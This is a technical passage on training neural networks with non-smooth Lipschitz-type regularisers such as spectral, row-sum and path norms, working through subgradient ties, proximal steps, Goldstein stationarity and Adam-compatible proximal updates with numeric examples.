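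*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) gives a rule for the subgradients of any norm, which we can apply to the row-sum norm. The rule uses the dual norm of $G$, which is the largest value of $\langle G,V\rangle$ over all matrices $V$ of norm at most 1. At a nonzero $W$, the subgradients are the matrices $G$ that have dual norm 1 and satisfy $\langle G,W\rangle=\|W\|$. For the row-sum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the largest absolute entries in each row.

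Working this out gives a simple recipe. Assign non-negative weights, adding up to 1, to the rows that share the largest sum, and assign zero to all other rows. Each row of $G$ is then the row's weight times the signs of the entries of $W$, and where an entry is zero, any number between $-1$ and $1$ may replace the sign. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{has the subgradients}\quad\begin{pmatrix}p&p\\(1-p)\,g&1-p\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0\le p\le1,\;\; -1\le g\le1.$$

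Here $p$ comes from the tie between the rows and $g$ from the zero entry. Code that takes the first row with the largest sum returns the subgradient with $p=1$.

### Why minimisation creates ties

Because the penalty pushes down only the largest singular value, that value tends to meet the next one, and from then on the two have to go down together. Consider the problem of minimising

$$\tfrac12\,\|W-\mathrm{diag}(2,\,1.9)\|_F^2+\tfrac12\,\|W\|,$$

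where $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm and the first term stands in for the training loss. If the second singular value were much smaller, the penalty would lower the first from 2 to 1.5. But it meets the second at 1.9, and from there the best choice is to lower both to a common value $t$. Setting the slope $(t-2)+(t-1.9)+0.5$ to zero gives $t=1.7$.

To confirm that $\mathrm{diag}(1.7,\,1.7)$ is the minimum, we need a subgradient of the penalty that cancels the gradient of the loss. The loss has gradient $\mathrm{diag}(-0.3,\,-0.2)$ there, so $\mathrm{diag}(0.6,\,0.4)$ must be a subgradient of the spectral norm. It is, because it is a 60/40 mixture of the two top directions.

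The weights of any mixture add up to 1, so the total pull on the tied values is always $\lambda$. In a larger matrix, that pull can be spread over many values. Suppose, still with $\lambda=0.5$, that the loss alone is smallest when the matrix has 100 singular values evenly spaced between 1 and 2. At the minimum of the regularised loss, the ten largest are tied at about 1.905 and the other ninety are unchanged.

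Bach and colleagues note the same tendency in vectors, where penalising the largest entry favours solutions with many entries of equal magnitude. They describe this as a possible drawback. Squaring the norm does not avoid it because, as they point out, with a convex loss the squared norm gives the same solutions as the norm itself for a different value of $\lambda$.

### What a gradient step does at the tie

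Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, supplies one pair of top singular vectors, $u$ and $v$. The resulting matrix $uv^\top$ has rank one, but the minimum requires $\mathrm{diag}(0.6,\,0.4)$, which has rank two. A vector between the two axes, such as $v=(0.775,\,0.632)$, gives $vv^\top$ the required diagonal entries of 0.6 and 0.4, but its off-diagonal entries are 0.49 instead of zero.

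Now start gradient descent exactly at the minimum, with a step size of 0.1, and suppose the software picks the first axis at the tie:

| Step | Diagonal of $W$ | Diagonal of the objective's subgradient | Length of the subgradient | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.7, 1.7) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.28 | 0.915 |
| 1 | (1.68, 1.72) | (−0.32, 0.32) | 0.45 | 0.927 |
| 2 | (1.712, 1.688) | (0.212, −0.212) | 0.30 | 0.920 |
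| 3 | (1.691, 1.709) | (−0.309, 0.309) | 0.44 | 0.921 |
| 4 | (1.722, 1.678) | (0.222, −0.222) | 0.31 | 0.924 |

The first step leaves the minimum and raises the objective, which a small enough descent step along a true gradient can't do. After that, which of the two values is larger keeps changing. The subgradient never becomes shorter than 0.28, because the gradients on the two sides of the tie stay different however close the steps get to it.

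Gradient descent approximates the right mixture only as an average over many steps. Of the first twenty steps, twelve penalise the first direction and eight the second, a 60/40 split. Because each step penalises only one direction, the weights keep jumping around the solution.

### The practical consequences

With a constant step size $\eta$, the first value in this example stays between $1.7-0.2\eta$ and $1.7+0.3\eta$, which is within 0.03 of the solution for $\eta=0.1$ and within 0.003 for $\eta=0.01$. To converge, the method therefore needs step sizes that decay towards zero, but not so fast that the weights stop short of the solution. A smooth penalty doesn't need this decay. If we replace the spectral norm by half the squared Frobenius norm, each step of size 0.1 reduces the distance to the minimum by 15%.

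Kinks also make it harder to tell when training has finished. Training is often stopped once the gradient is small, but in the example the subgradient has a length of 0.28 even at the minimum. Bach and colleagues regard stopping rules based on small gradients or small changes as weak. For convex problems they recommend the duality gap, which bounds how far the objective is from its lowest value. Neural network losses are not convex, so this check is not generally available.

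The weights also do not reach the exact structure that motivated the penalty. The two singular values in the table are close, but after the first step they are not equal. For the same reason, Bach and colleagues report that subgradient descent with sparsity penalties usually gives solutions with no exact zeros. A proximal step, by contrast, reaches $\mathrm{diag}(1.7,\,1.7)$ exactly.

Convergence guarantees are also slower for non-smooth functions. For smooth convex functions, gradient descent with exact gradients brings the objective to within order $1/k$ of its minimum after $k$ steps. For non-smooth convex functions, the guarantee for subgradient descent is of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, with an extra factor of $\log k$ in the version that Bach and colleagues cite. Reducing the error bound tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps in the non-smooth case, compared with ten times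 as many in the smooth case.

That comparison overstates the loss of speed in neural network training, where small batches of data make the gradients noisy anyway. *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) lists the known rates for noisy gradients. For smooth functions, convex or not, the gradient shrinks at a rate of $k^{-1/4}$. The rate is the same for weakly convex functions, which become convex when you add a large enough multiple of the squared distance from the origin. Because these functions may have kinks, the guarantee is for the gradient of a smoothed version. A loss whose gradient changes at a bounded rate, plus a spectral norm penalty, is weakly convex, so with noisy gradients its kinks do not worsen the exponent.

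Power iteration adds a further error near a tie. Each round multiplies the second direction's share of the estimate, relative to the first, by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. For $\mathrm{diag}(1.712,\,1.688)$ from the table, this factor is 0.972, so it takes 25 rounds to halve the relative share and 82 to reduce it to a tenth. With only one round per training step, the top direction in the example will have switched long before that.

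Power iteration can estimate the norm accurately and still get the gradient wrong. Starting from $v=(0.707,\,0.707)$, 45 degrees away from the top direction, it estimates the norm at 1.700 instead of 1.712, an error of 0.7%. But the estimated gradient $uv^\top$ has four entries of about 0.5, whereas the true gradient is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$.

The estimated gradient is still about as useful as the exact one for subgradient descent, because it is almost a subgradient. For any matrix $Y$ and unit vectors $u$ and $v$, $u^\top Yv$ is at most the spectral norm of $Y$. The estimate therefore defines a plane that never rises above the graph of the norm and lies only 0.012 below it at the current weights. However, the estimate does not show which direction has the largest singular value.

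### Does gradient training rule these regularisers out?

Amini (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Deep Learning Based on Sparse Coding for Data Classification* (Sharif University of Technology), argues that a non-smooth regulariser would impose the Parseval condition, under which the singular values equal 1, better than a smooth one. But Amini writes in the abstract that such terms "cannot be added to training formulations" because deep networks train with gradient-based methods. This limitation motivates a different training algorithm.

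The claim that gradient descent struggles at kinks is false if taken literally. Yoshida and Miyato trained networks with a squared spectral norm, and Bansal and colleagues did so with SRIP and the largest-entry penalty, all of which are non-smooth. ReLU also has a kink at zero, so almost every modern image classifier that uses it has a non-smooth training loss, and gradient methods train these networks well.

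The success of ReLU networks shows that kinks do not prevent useful training, but not that gradient descent can reach the exact ties or zeros that a regulariser may favour. Nothing in particular makes training stop where a ReLU unit's input is exactly zero, and stopping nearby does little harm. A norm penalty, however, often has its minimum exactly at a tie.

Davis and colleagues provide a theoretical answer. They study the stochastic subgradient method, which updates the weights $x_k$ by

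$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha_k(y_k+\xi_k),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the step size, $y_k$ is a subgradient and $\xi_k$ is random noise, such as that from using small batches. Ordinary subgradients do not suffice here, because a non-convex function can dip below every straight line through a point of its graph. Davis and colleagues use the Clarke subdifferential instead. To form it at a point, one collects the limits of gradients at nearby points where the function is differentiable, and then adds all weighted mixtures of these limits. For convex functions this gives the usual subdifferential.

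Their theorem applies to "tame" functions, whose graphs consist, roughly, of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together in a regular way. These include functions built from polynomials, exponentials, logarithms, absolute values and maxima, and so include the usual ReLU network losses. The spectral and row-sum norms are also tame, since both are maxima of simple expressions. Sums of such functions are tame too, so the theorem covers a ReLU network trained with either penalty.

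The proof compares the sequence of weights with a continuous curve, which the weights follow as the step sizes shrink. The curve always moves against some subgradient. For tame functions, the chain rule still holds along such a curve, so the curve moves against the shortest subgradient, and the objective decreases at a rate equal to the square of that subgradient's length. The curve can therefore stop only where zero is a subgradient.

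In our matrix example, the two values tie at $\mathrm{diag}(1.8,\,1.8)$, where the two sides supply the subgradients $\mathrm{diag}(0.3,\,-0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(-0.2,\,0.4)$. Using either one alone would break the tie. The shortest mixture is $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,0.1)$, again with weights of 60% and 40%, so the continuous path keeps the two values equal as it descends to 1.7. Small discrete steps zigzag around this path, and the zigzag narrows as the steps get smaller.

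The theorem makes three main assumptions about the training run:

- The step sizes must add up to infinity, but their squares must have a finite sum. The choice $\alpha_k=0.1/k$ satisfies both conditions. A constant step size does not, and neither does $0.1/\sqrt{k}$, which is common in convex theory.
- The weights must stay bounded. Davis and colleagues assume this and say that one has to check it for each algorithm.
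- Each $y_k$ must be a true Clarke subgradient, and the noise must average to zero.

Automatic differentiation can violate the last condition. The function $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation returns 0 at $x=0$ if the software sets ReLU's slope there to 0. Stopping power iteration early also introduces errors that don't average to zero. The theorem covers only the plain subgradient method, not adaptive methods such as Adam.

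Under these assumptions, the objective values converge, and every limit point of the weights is critical, meaning that its Clarke subdifferential contains zero. A critical point need not be a minimum. For example, $-|x|$ has its maximum at zero, which is critical because the Clarke subdifferential there is $[-1,1]$. The theorem gives no rate for tame functions in general, so it does not bound how close the weights are to a critical point after a given number of steps. Even if the limit is an exact tie, the weights may not be exactly tied at any step.

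A more defensible version of Amini's claim would be that gradient training can use a non-smooth regulariser but cannot be relied on to produce its exact structure. This may not matter to someone who only wants smaller norms, but it matters much more if the kink is meant to make singular values exactly equal or weights exactly zero.

### Goldstein stationarity

A theory that gives convergence rates first needs a test for whether a point is nearly critical. One possible test is whether the point has a Clarke subgradient of length at most 0.1. In the matrix example, a diagonal matrix near the minimum passes only if its two values are exactly equal, because otherwise its only subgradient is the gradient, which has length at least 0.28. After the first step, none of the points in the table passes. Xia, Lin and Deng (2025) note in *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* that finding such points is intractable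 in general.

The usual remedy is to look at the subgradients in a small neighbourhood. The Goldstein subdifferential at $x$ contains the Clarke subgradients at all points within distance $\delta$ of $x$, and all weighted averages of them. If this set contains a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$, then $x$ is $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-Goldstein stationary.

After step 3 in the table, the weights have singular values of 1.691 and 1.709. The gradient there has length 0.44, which does not indicate that the minimum is nearby. But some points within a distance of 0.02 are on the other side of the tie, where the gradient is close to $\mathrm{diag}(0.2,\,-0.2)$. Mixing about 61% of this gradient with 39% of the one at the current point gives zero. The current point is therefore Goldstein stationary for $\delta=0.02$ and every positive $\varepsilon$, which is consistent with it being almost optimal.

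Algorithms exist that find such points within a bounded number of steps, but the bounds depend on a Lipschitz constant. This constant is separate from the one that limits the effect of adversarial perturbations. It says how fast the training objective can change when the weights change, with the data held fixed. Call it $L$. Xia and colleagues quote a bound for an earlier method that uses only values of the objective:

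$$O\!\left(d^{3/2}\left(\frac{L^4}{\varepsilon^4}+\frac{\Delta L^3}{\delta\,\varepsilon^4}\right)\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\Delta$ measures how far the starting value of the objective is above its minimum. Doubling $L$ multiplies the first term by 16 and the second by 8.

The subgradients of the spectral norm have a Frobenius norm of at most 1, so a penalty $\lambda\|W\|$ on one layer raises $L$ by at most $\lambda$. If $L$ is very large, the cause is usually the rest of the objective.

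### When the objective is extremely steep

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that $L$ can grow exponentially with depth in networks with batch normalisation. This common type of layer rescales each feature according to its values across a batch of inputs. In the paper's simplified version, the batch is a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature, and the layer divides each column by its length. This growth can happen even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network has no activation functions.

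A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a batch has two inputs with two features, its two columns are almost parallel, and each weight matrix is a 30-degree rotation that mixes them. A rotation has spectral norm 1, so it does not increase the overall size of the batch, but it makes one column shorter than the other. Dividing the short column by its length then magnifies the remaining difference between the columns. While the angle between them is small, it doubles with each layer, but columns that are exactly parallel stay parallel.

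After ten layers, an angle of 0.001 would grow to order 1, while an angle of exactly zero would remain zero, so two nearly identical batches can have very different outputs. The general proof by Soleymani and colleagues uses the same contrast between a batch matrix that has lost a dimension and one that has almost lost it. To show that the network is also this sensitive to its weights, they feed in the identity matrix and put the two batches into the first layer's weights. A tiny change to these weights then changes the output just as much.

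They show that this steepness carries over to a training objective that measures the distance between the network's output and a target output. The constant $L$ can therefore be exponential in the number of weights $d$. For this family of networks, a bound that contains $L^3$ grows exponentially with $d$, even if $d$ does not appear in it.

A better general-purpose method would not remove the problem. Soleymani and colleagues use an existing lower bound to show that no randomised method based on function values and gradients can find Goldstein stationary points of all Lipschitz functions using a number of evaluations that is polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ and depends on $L$ only through its logarithm. This is a worst-case result, so a method designed for neural networks could still do better.

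It is also unclear how often training encounters such steepness. Soleymani and colleagues tested sensitivity to inputs, using a search to choose layer rotations that would make the effect large. Specially constructed pairs of inputs moved apart exponentially with depth, but for random pairs of nearby inputs in the same network, the median and 95th-percentile growth stayed nearly flat. Optimisation depends on sensitivity to the weights during a real training run, which the experiment did not measure.

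They propose a weaker goal called probabilistic Goldstein stationarity. Ordinary Goldstein stationarity fails if there is even one direction in which every nearby subgradient has a slope above $\varepsilon$. The weaker version allows such directions if they make up only a small share of all directions. An algorithm that compares function values can find points that meet this weaker condition, using a number of queries that does not depend on $L$.

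In high dimensions, this goal is easy to meet even where the function is still falling steadily, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. With a million weights and a gradient of length 1, the slope in a random direction is typically about 0.001. A function that falls steadily at rate 1 would therefore pass the test everywhere for a threshold of 0.01. Soleymani and colleagues describe their definition as a starting point, and it would need considerable strengthening before anyone could use it to decide when to stop training.

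Their result about inputs matters for Lipschitz regularisers because the layer-product bound assumes that everything between the weight matrices has a known, small Lipschitz constant, and batch normalisation may not have one. In their construction all weight matrices are orthogonal, so every layer would meet a Parseval penalty's target exactly, yet an exponentially small change to the input can flip the classification. They also tested a trained ResNet56, a 56-layer image classifier, with random noise. Noise that kept each image's singular directions harmed accuracy much less than pixel-wise noise of the same energy, as their theory predicts. After training, however, standard batch normalisation uses stored averages, so it becomes a fixed rescaling that can be included in the layer's norm. The exponential result therefore applies more directly to training than to use.

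Many objectives have no finite $L$ at all. The squared spectral norm penalty $\tfrac12\sigma_1^2$ is an example, because its subgradients have length up to $\sigma_1$, which grows without limit as the weights grow. Xia and colleagues replace the single constant with a limit that may vary from place to place. They require that at each point $x$, every subgradient has length at most $\alpha(x)$, and that $\alpha$ does not change too abruptly:

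$$|\alpha(x)-\alpha(y)|\le\beta(x,\,\|x-y\|).$$

The squared penalty meets this condition with $\alpha(W)=\sigma_1(W)$ and $\beta(W,r)=r$, because adding a matrix of Frobenius norm $r$ to $W$ changes the largest singular value of $W$ by at most $r$.

Their method replaces the objective $f(x)$ with its average over a ball of radius $\delta$ around $x$. Averaging removes the kinks, and the gradient of the averaged function always belongs to the Goldstein subdifferential of the original. The method estimates this gradient by choosing a random direction $w$ of length 1 and computing

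$$\frac{d}{2\delta}\,\bigl(f(x+\delta w)-f(x-\delta w)\bigr)\,w.$$

The basic version finds a Goldstein stationary point with high probability after $d^{5/2}\delta^{-1}\varepsilon^{-4}$ evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. A version that reduces the noise in the estimates needs about $d^{3/2}\delta^{-1}\varepsilon^{-3}$. Local steepness still affects the step sizes, so dropping the global constant does not make a very steep objective easy to optimise.

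The method suits problems where gradients are unavailable, the setting Xia and colleagues had in mind. For a network with a million weights and $\delta=\varepsilon=0.1$, the better bound is about $10^{13}$ evaluations of the objective, before constants and logarithms.

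## Training with proximal steps

Randomised smoothing needs so many evaluations because it treats the whole training objective as a black box. But the objective consists of the data loss $f$, which takes a lot of computation to evaluate, and the penalty $\lambda R$, which has a simple formula with kinks in known places. Proximal methods handle the two separately, following the gradient of the loss and solving a small minimisation problem exactly for the penalty.

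That small problem is the proximal step. Starting from a matrix $Z$, it finds

$$\operatorname{prox}(Z)=\arg\min_W\Bigl\{\lambda R(W)+\tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|W-Z\|_F^2\Bigr\},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first term favours a small penalty, and the second keeps $W$ near $Z$. One round of the proximal gradient method then consists of two moves:

1. Take a gradient step on the data loss alone, $Z=W_k-\eta\nabla f(W_k)$.
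2. Take a proximal step from there, $W_{k+1}=\operatorname{prox}(Z)$.

### How the method lands on a kink

At the minimum of the small problem, zero must be a subgradient. Writing this condition out gives

$$W_{k+1}=W_k-\eta\,\bigl(\nabla f(W_k)+\lambda G\bigr),\qquad G\in\partial R(W_{k+1}).$$

This looks like subgradient descent, except that $G$ is a subgradient at the new point instead of the old one. If the new point is a kink, it has many subgradients, and the minimisation gives the one that makes the equation hold, whereas subgradient descent uses whichever one the software returns.

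For a single weight with $R(w)=|w|$ and $\eta\lambda=0.05$, the proximal step sets every $z$ between $-0.05$ and $0.05$ to exactly zero, so the gradient step only has to land near the kink. The method also stays there once it arrives. If $W_{k+1}=W_k$, the equation reduces to $\nabla f(W)+\lambda G=0$, which is the condition for a minimum when the objective is convex.

Zhu and Huang (2026), in *Proximal Adam algorithm for nonsmooth composite optimization and linear convergence*, restate the standard guarantees. With exact gradients, a smooth convex loss and a convex regulariser, the objective comes within order $1/k$ of its minimum after $k$ steps, so the regulariser's kinks do not worsen the rate. An accelerated version achieves $1/k^2$. If the loss is smooth but not convex, the method still approaches a stationary point. However, these results require a smooth loss, and a ReLU network's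 loss has kinks that the proximal step does not handle. A network needs a smooth activation, such as tanh, for the theory to apply.

### The spectral norm

The Frobenius distance does not change when one rotates both matrices, and for given singular values it is smallest when $W$ has the same singular vectors as $Z$. The problem therefore reduces to choosing singular values. Let $\sigma_i$ be those of $Z$, and suppose that the largest one allowed in $W$ is $t$. The cheapest way to respect this limit is to lower every $\sigma_i$ above $t$ to $t$ and leave the rest alone. Multiplied by $\eta$, the cost is then

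$$\eta\lambda t+\tfrac12\sum_i\max(\sigma_i-t,\,0)^2 .$$

Its slope in $t$ is $\eta\lambda-\sum_i\max(\sigma_i-t,0)$, so the proximal step clips the singular values at the level $t$ where the amounts removed add up to $\eta\lambda$. If the singular values sum to less than $\eta\lambda$, the result is the zero matrix.

For $Z=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,1.9)$ with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\eta=1$, solving $(2-t)+(1.9-t)=0.5$ gives $t=1.7$. A single proximal step therefore gives the exact solution $\mathrm{diag}(1.7,\,1.7)$, while subgradient descent kept jumping around it.

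A step size of 1 happens to solve this problem in one round because the stand-in loss is a squared distance. With $\eta=0.1$, starting again from $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,1.9)$, each round can remove at most 0.05 in total from the two values. The first two rounds lower the larger value to 1.95 and then to 1.905. The third brings both to 1.882. From then on they stay exactly equal, and their distance from 1.7 shrinks by 10% per round without any need to decay the step size.

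The proximal step for Yoshida and Miyato's squared penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sigma_1^2$, also clips the singular values, but at a threshold $t$ where the amounts removed add up to $\eta\lambda t$. For the same matrix and $\eta=1$, this gives $3.9-2t=0.5t$, so $t=1.56$.

Clipping takes a lot of computation because it needs a singular value decomposition of each penalised layer in every round. The number of multiplications grows as $mn\cdot\min(m,n)$ for an $m\times n$ matrix, so a 1,000-by-1,000 layer needs a billion, times a constant factor that is usually well above 1. By comparison, a forward and backward pass of 100 examples through the same layer takes about 300 million multiplications, and one round of power iteration takes 2 million.

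Only the singular values above $t$ and their vectors matter, so a partial decomposition is enough:

$$W_{k+1}=Z-\sum_{\sigma_i>t}(\sigma_i-t)\,u_iv_i^\top .$$

This saves a lot of computation early in training, when only one or two values exceed $t$. It saves less later, because the penalty makes more and more of the values tie. A compromise that takes less computation is to clip only every tenth round, with ten times the allowance. Ten clips with no gradient steps between them have exactly the same effect as one clip with their combined allowance, so the only error comes from taking gradient steps without the postponed clips between them.

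### Absolute sums and row sums

If $R$ is the sum of the absolute values of all weights, often called the L1 norm, the problem splits into one problem per weight. The solution is the soft threshold, which moves each weight towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ and sets it to zero if it would cross. This takes one pass over the matrix. The L1 norm is at least as large as the largest row sum, so it also limits amplification, though very loosely.

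For any norm, the proximal step subtracts from $Z$ its projection onto the dual ball of radius $\eta\lambda$, that is, the nearest matrix whose dual norm is at most $\eta\lambda$. Clipping fits this pattern, because the singular values of the part it removes add up to $\eta\lambda$. The row-sum norm matches perturbations measured by their largest coordinate. Its dual is the sum of the largest absolute entry in each row, so its proximal step subtracts the matrix closest to $Z$ for which this sum is at most $\eta\lambda$.

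In practice, this means applying a separate soft threshold $\tau_i$ to each row. The thresholds add up to $\eta\lambda$, and they bring every row whose sum exceeds some level $t$ down to exactly $t$. Rows that are already below $t$ have $\tau_i=0$. Consider

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \eta\lambda=0.5 .$$

The first row has two entries to shrink, so $3-2\tau_1=t$. The second has only one, so $3-\tau_2=t$. Together with $\tau_1+\tau_2=0.5$, this gives $\tau_1=0.167$, $\tau_2=0.333$ and $t=2.667$. The new rows are $(0.833,\,1.833)$ and $(0,\,2.667)$. Their sums are equal, and the zero entry is still zero.

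An implementation sorts the entries within each row, keeps running totals, and searches for $t$. Sorting takes most of the time, at about $mn\log n$ operations, so the step takes far less computation than a singular value decomposition. For convolutional layers whose filters move one position at a time, the step can be applied directly to the reshaped matrix. Singular value clipping cannot be applied this way, and clipping the singular values of the full layer would usually turn a small filter into one as large as the image.

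### The 1-path-norm

All these penalties treat each layer separately, so they inherit the slack of the layer-product bound. The 1-path-norm avoids some of it. A path runs from one input through one hidden unit to one output, and its weight is the product of the two weights along the way. The norm adds up the absolute values of all the path weights. For a network with one hidden layer,

$$P(W_1,W_2)=\sum_{i,j,k}|(W_2)_{ij}|\,|(W_1)_{jk}| .$$

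*Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (2020) proves that this quantity bounds the Lipschitz constant when the activation is differentiable. Suppose the network has one output and the activation's slope always lies between 0 and 1. The output's slope with respect to input $k$ is then a sum, over the hidden units, of path weights multiplied by activation slopes, so its absolute value is at most $\sum_j|(W_2)_{1j}||(W_1)_{jk}|$. If every input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the output changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of these bounds over $k$, which is $\varepsilon P$.

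The path norm never exceeds the product of the two layers' row-sum norms. It multiplies each outgoing weight by the row sum of its own hidden unit, whereas the layer product multiplies every outgoing weight by the largest row sum. In the example network from the beginning, with $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, a ReLU and $W_2=[1\;\;1]$, both layers have a row-sum norm of 2, so the layer product is 4. The path norm is $1\times2+1\times0.5=2.5$. With both units on, raising both inputs by $\varepsilon$ raises the output by $2.5\,\varepsilon$, so the true constant is also 2.5.

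The bound is exact here because no weight is negative. If two hidden units both compute $\max(0,x_1)$ and the output subtracts one from the other, the network always returns zero, but its path norm is 2. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes neither the function nor the path norm, although it can change layer penalties.

The path norm is non-convex because it multiplies weights together. With one weight in each layer, it is $|vw|$, which is 0 at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ but 1 at their midpoint. Its proximal step still has a closed form.

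First, the norm is a sum over hidden units, and each unit contributes the absolute sum of its incoming weights times that of its outgoing weights. The step can therefore deal with one unit at a time. Second, changing the sign of a weight never lowers the penalty, so the solution keeps the signs of $Z$, and one can work with absolute values. Let $a$ and $b$ be the absolute incoming and outgoing weights of a unit in $Z$, and $w$ and $v$ the new ones. The conditions for a minimum are two linked soft thresholds:

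$$w_k=\max\Bigl(a_k-\eta\lambda\sum_i v_i,\;0\Bigr),\qquad v_i=\max\Bigl(b_i-\eta\lambda\sum_k w_k,\;0\Bigr).$$

If we knew how many weights on each side stay above zero, we could find the two sums by solving a pair of linear equations. The weights that stay above zero are always the largest entries, so the algorithm sorts both lists and searches for the pair of counts whose solution leaves exactly that many weights above zero on each side.

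For example, take incoming weights 2 and 0.1, an outgoing weight of 1, and $\eta\lambda=0.2$. If all three stayed nonzero, the outgoing weight would be 0.63 and the threshold for the incoming weights would be 0.126, which would make the second one negative. If the second incoming weight is set to zero instead, the solution is $v=0.625$ and $w=(1.875,\,0)$. This is consistent, because the threshold is then 0.125, which is still above 0.1. The unit's contribution to the path norm drops from 2.1 to 1.17.

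The non-convexity of the product of sums does no harm as long as the squared distance curves upwards more strongly than the product curves downwards. For a unit with $n$ incoming and $m$ outgoing weights, this holds whenever $\eta\lambda\sqrt{nm}<1$. With 784 pixels and 10 classes, any $\eta\lambda$ below 0.011 rules out a second, misleading solution. For larger values, the algorithm has to compare the objective values of the candidate solutions.

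### What the path norm achieved in experiments

*PathProx* (2022) studies a closely related norm, the $\ell_2$ path norm, which for each hidden unit multiplies the Euclidean lengths of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors. In a ReLU network, minimising weight decay over all rescalings of a unit gives exactly this product, so the two penalties favour the same functions. *PathProx* trained networks with the proximal method on the path-norm objective, with stochastic gradient descent on the same objective, and with stochastic gradient descent on ordinary weight decay, then compared all three on the weight-decay objective. The proximal version converged faster than the two gradient versions, which converged at about the same speed, so the gain came from the proximal step rather than from rewriting the penalty.

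For more than one hidden layer, the path norm becomes

$$P(W_1,\dots,W_L)=\mathbf 1^\top|W_L|\cdots|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and the bars replace every entry by its absolute value. To compute it, one replaces the weights by their absolute values, removes the activations, feeds in a vector of ones and adds up the outputs. Latorre, Bonnet and colleagues, in *1-Path-Norm Regularization of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for a single output it still lies between the Lipschitz constant and the product of the row-sum norms. Their proof also covers ReLU. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extends the definition to ReLU networks with skip connections and max pooling.

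With several layers, the units no longer separate, so the proximal step no longer has a closed form. Latorre and colleagues again fix the signs and work with non-negative weights, where the path norm is a smooth polynomial. They then solve each proximal problem approximately with a short optimisation run, using forward and backward passes through the modified network.

They presented this work as a poster in an affinity workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2023, with experiments on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. In fully connected networks, the path norm gave lower classification error and better robustness than weight decay or no regulariser. Latorre and colleagues found that proximal training worked better than automatic differentiation when some training labels were wrong. The poster's curves, averaged over five runs, measure robustness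 to image noise. Neither wrong labels nor random noise tests the worst case, so these results do not show how well deep networks trained this way would withstand adversarial perturbations. Latorre Gomez (2023) also lists the extension among the contributions of a doctoral thesis, *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks*.

### Minibatch noise

The guarantees above assume exact gradients, but training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. With these noisy estimates, the proximal step still produces exact zeros and ties, but these may differ from round to round.

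In the matrix example, the gradient step at $\mathrm{diag}(1.7,\,1.7)$ separates the two values by $0.1\,\eta$, and the proximal step can close a gap of up to $\eta\lambda=0.5\,\eta$. If the two diagonal entries of the gradient are noisy, the tie between the values survives only when the difference between the two noise terms lies between $-0.4$ and $0.6$. When this difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, the tie breaks less than once in ten thousand rounds. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it breaks in a third of the rounds that start from a tie.

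This condition does not depend on the step size. Smaller steps narrow the gaps between values that were tied, but the ties break just as often. Reducing the noise does help, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 requires batches 25 times as large. One should also measure the norms and save the weights after the proximal step, not between it and the gradient step, which can break the structure even without noise.

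Theory runs into the same noise. Yun, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A General Family of Stochastic Proximal Gradient Methods for Deep Learning*, prove a bound for noisy gradients and possibly non-convex regularisers. After $T$ rounds, the expected squared distance from zero to the subdifferential, at a randomly chosen round, is at most

$$\frac{Q_1\sigma^2}{T}\sum_t\frac1{b_t}+\frac{Q_2\Delta+Q_3}{T},$$

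where $b_t$ is the batch size, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise, $\Delta$ measures how far the start is from the optimum, and the $Q$s are constants. With a fixed batch size $b$, the first term equals $Q_1\sigma^2/b$ however long training runs. To make the whole bound shrink as $1/T$, the batch size has to grow in proportion to $T$. The total number of gradient evaluations needed to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ is then of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, the same as for smooth non-convex training without a regulariser.

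### Adam changes the proximal problem

The training method Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the step for weight $i$ by $d_i$, roughly the root of the average squared gradient. Adding the usual proximal step after an Adam update solves the wrong problem, because the combined method can stop only where $\nabla f_i/d_i+\lambda G_i=0$, or $\nabla f_i=-\lambda d_iG_i$. Each weight thus gets its own penalty strength $\lambda d_i$, which depends on the history of its gradients.

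In the matrix example, suppose that noise keeps the scaling at 0.5 for the first diagonal entry and 2 for the second. The mismatched method settles where $(2-t)/0.5+(1.9-t)/2=0.5$, which gives $t=1.78$ instead of 1.7. The two singular values are still exactly equal, so the run would show no sign of the error.

The remedy is to measure the distance in the proximal step with the same weights:

$$\arg\min_W\Bigl\{\lambda R(W)+\tfrac1{2\eta}\sum_i d_i\,(W_i-Z_i)^2\Bigr\}.$$

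The factors $d_i$ then cancel at a stationary point, so the solution is the intended one. *Proximal Adam* (Melchior, Joseph and Moolekamp, 2019) combined Adam-type scaling with proximal steps for convex losses and penalties. Yun and colleagues later covered non-convex losses and regularisers, and a range of scalings.

The change is easy for the L1 norm, where the soft threshold for weight $i$ becomes $\eta\lambda/d_i$. Sort-and-search still solves the proximal step for the row-sum norm, with a threshold of $\tau_i/d_{ij}$ for entry $(i,j)$, and for the 1-path-norm of a shallow network.

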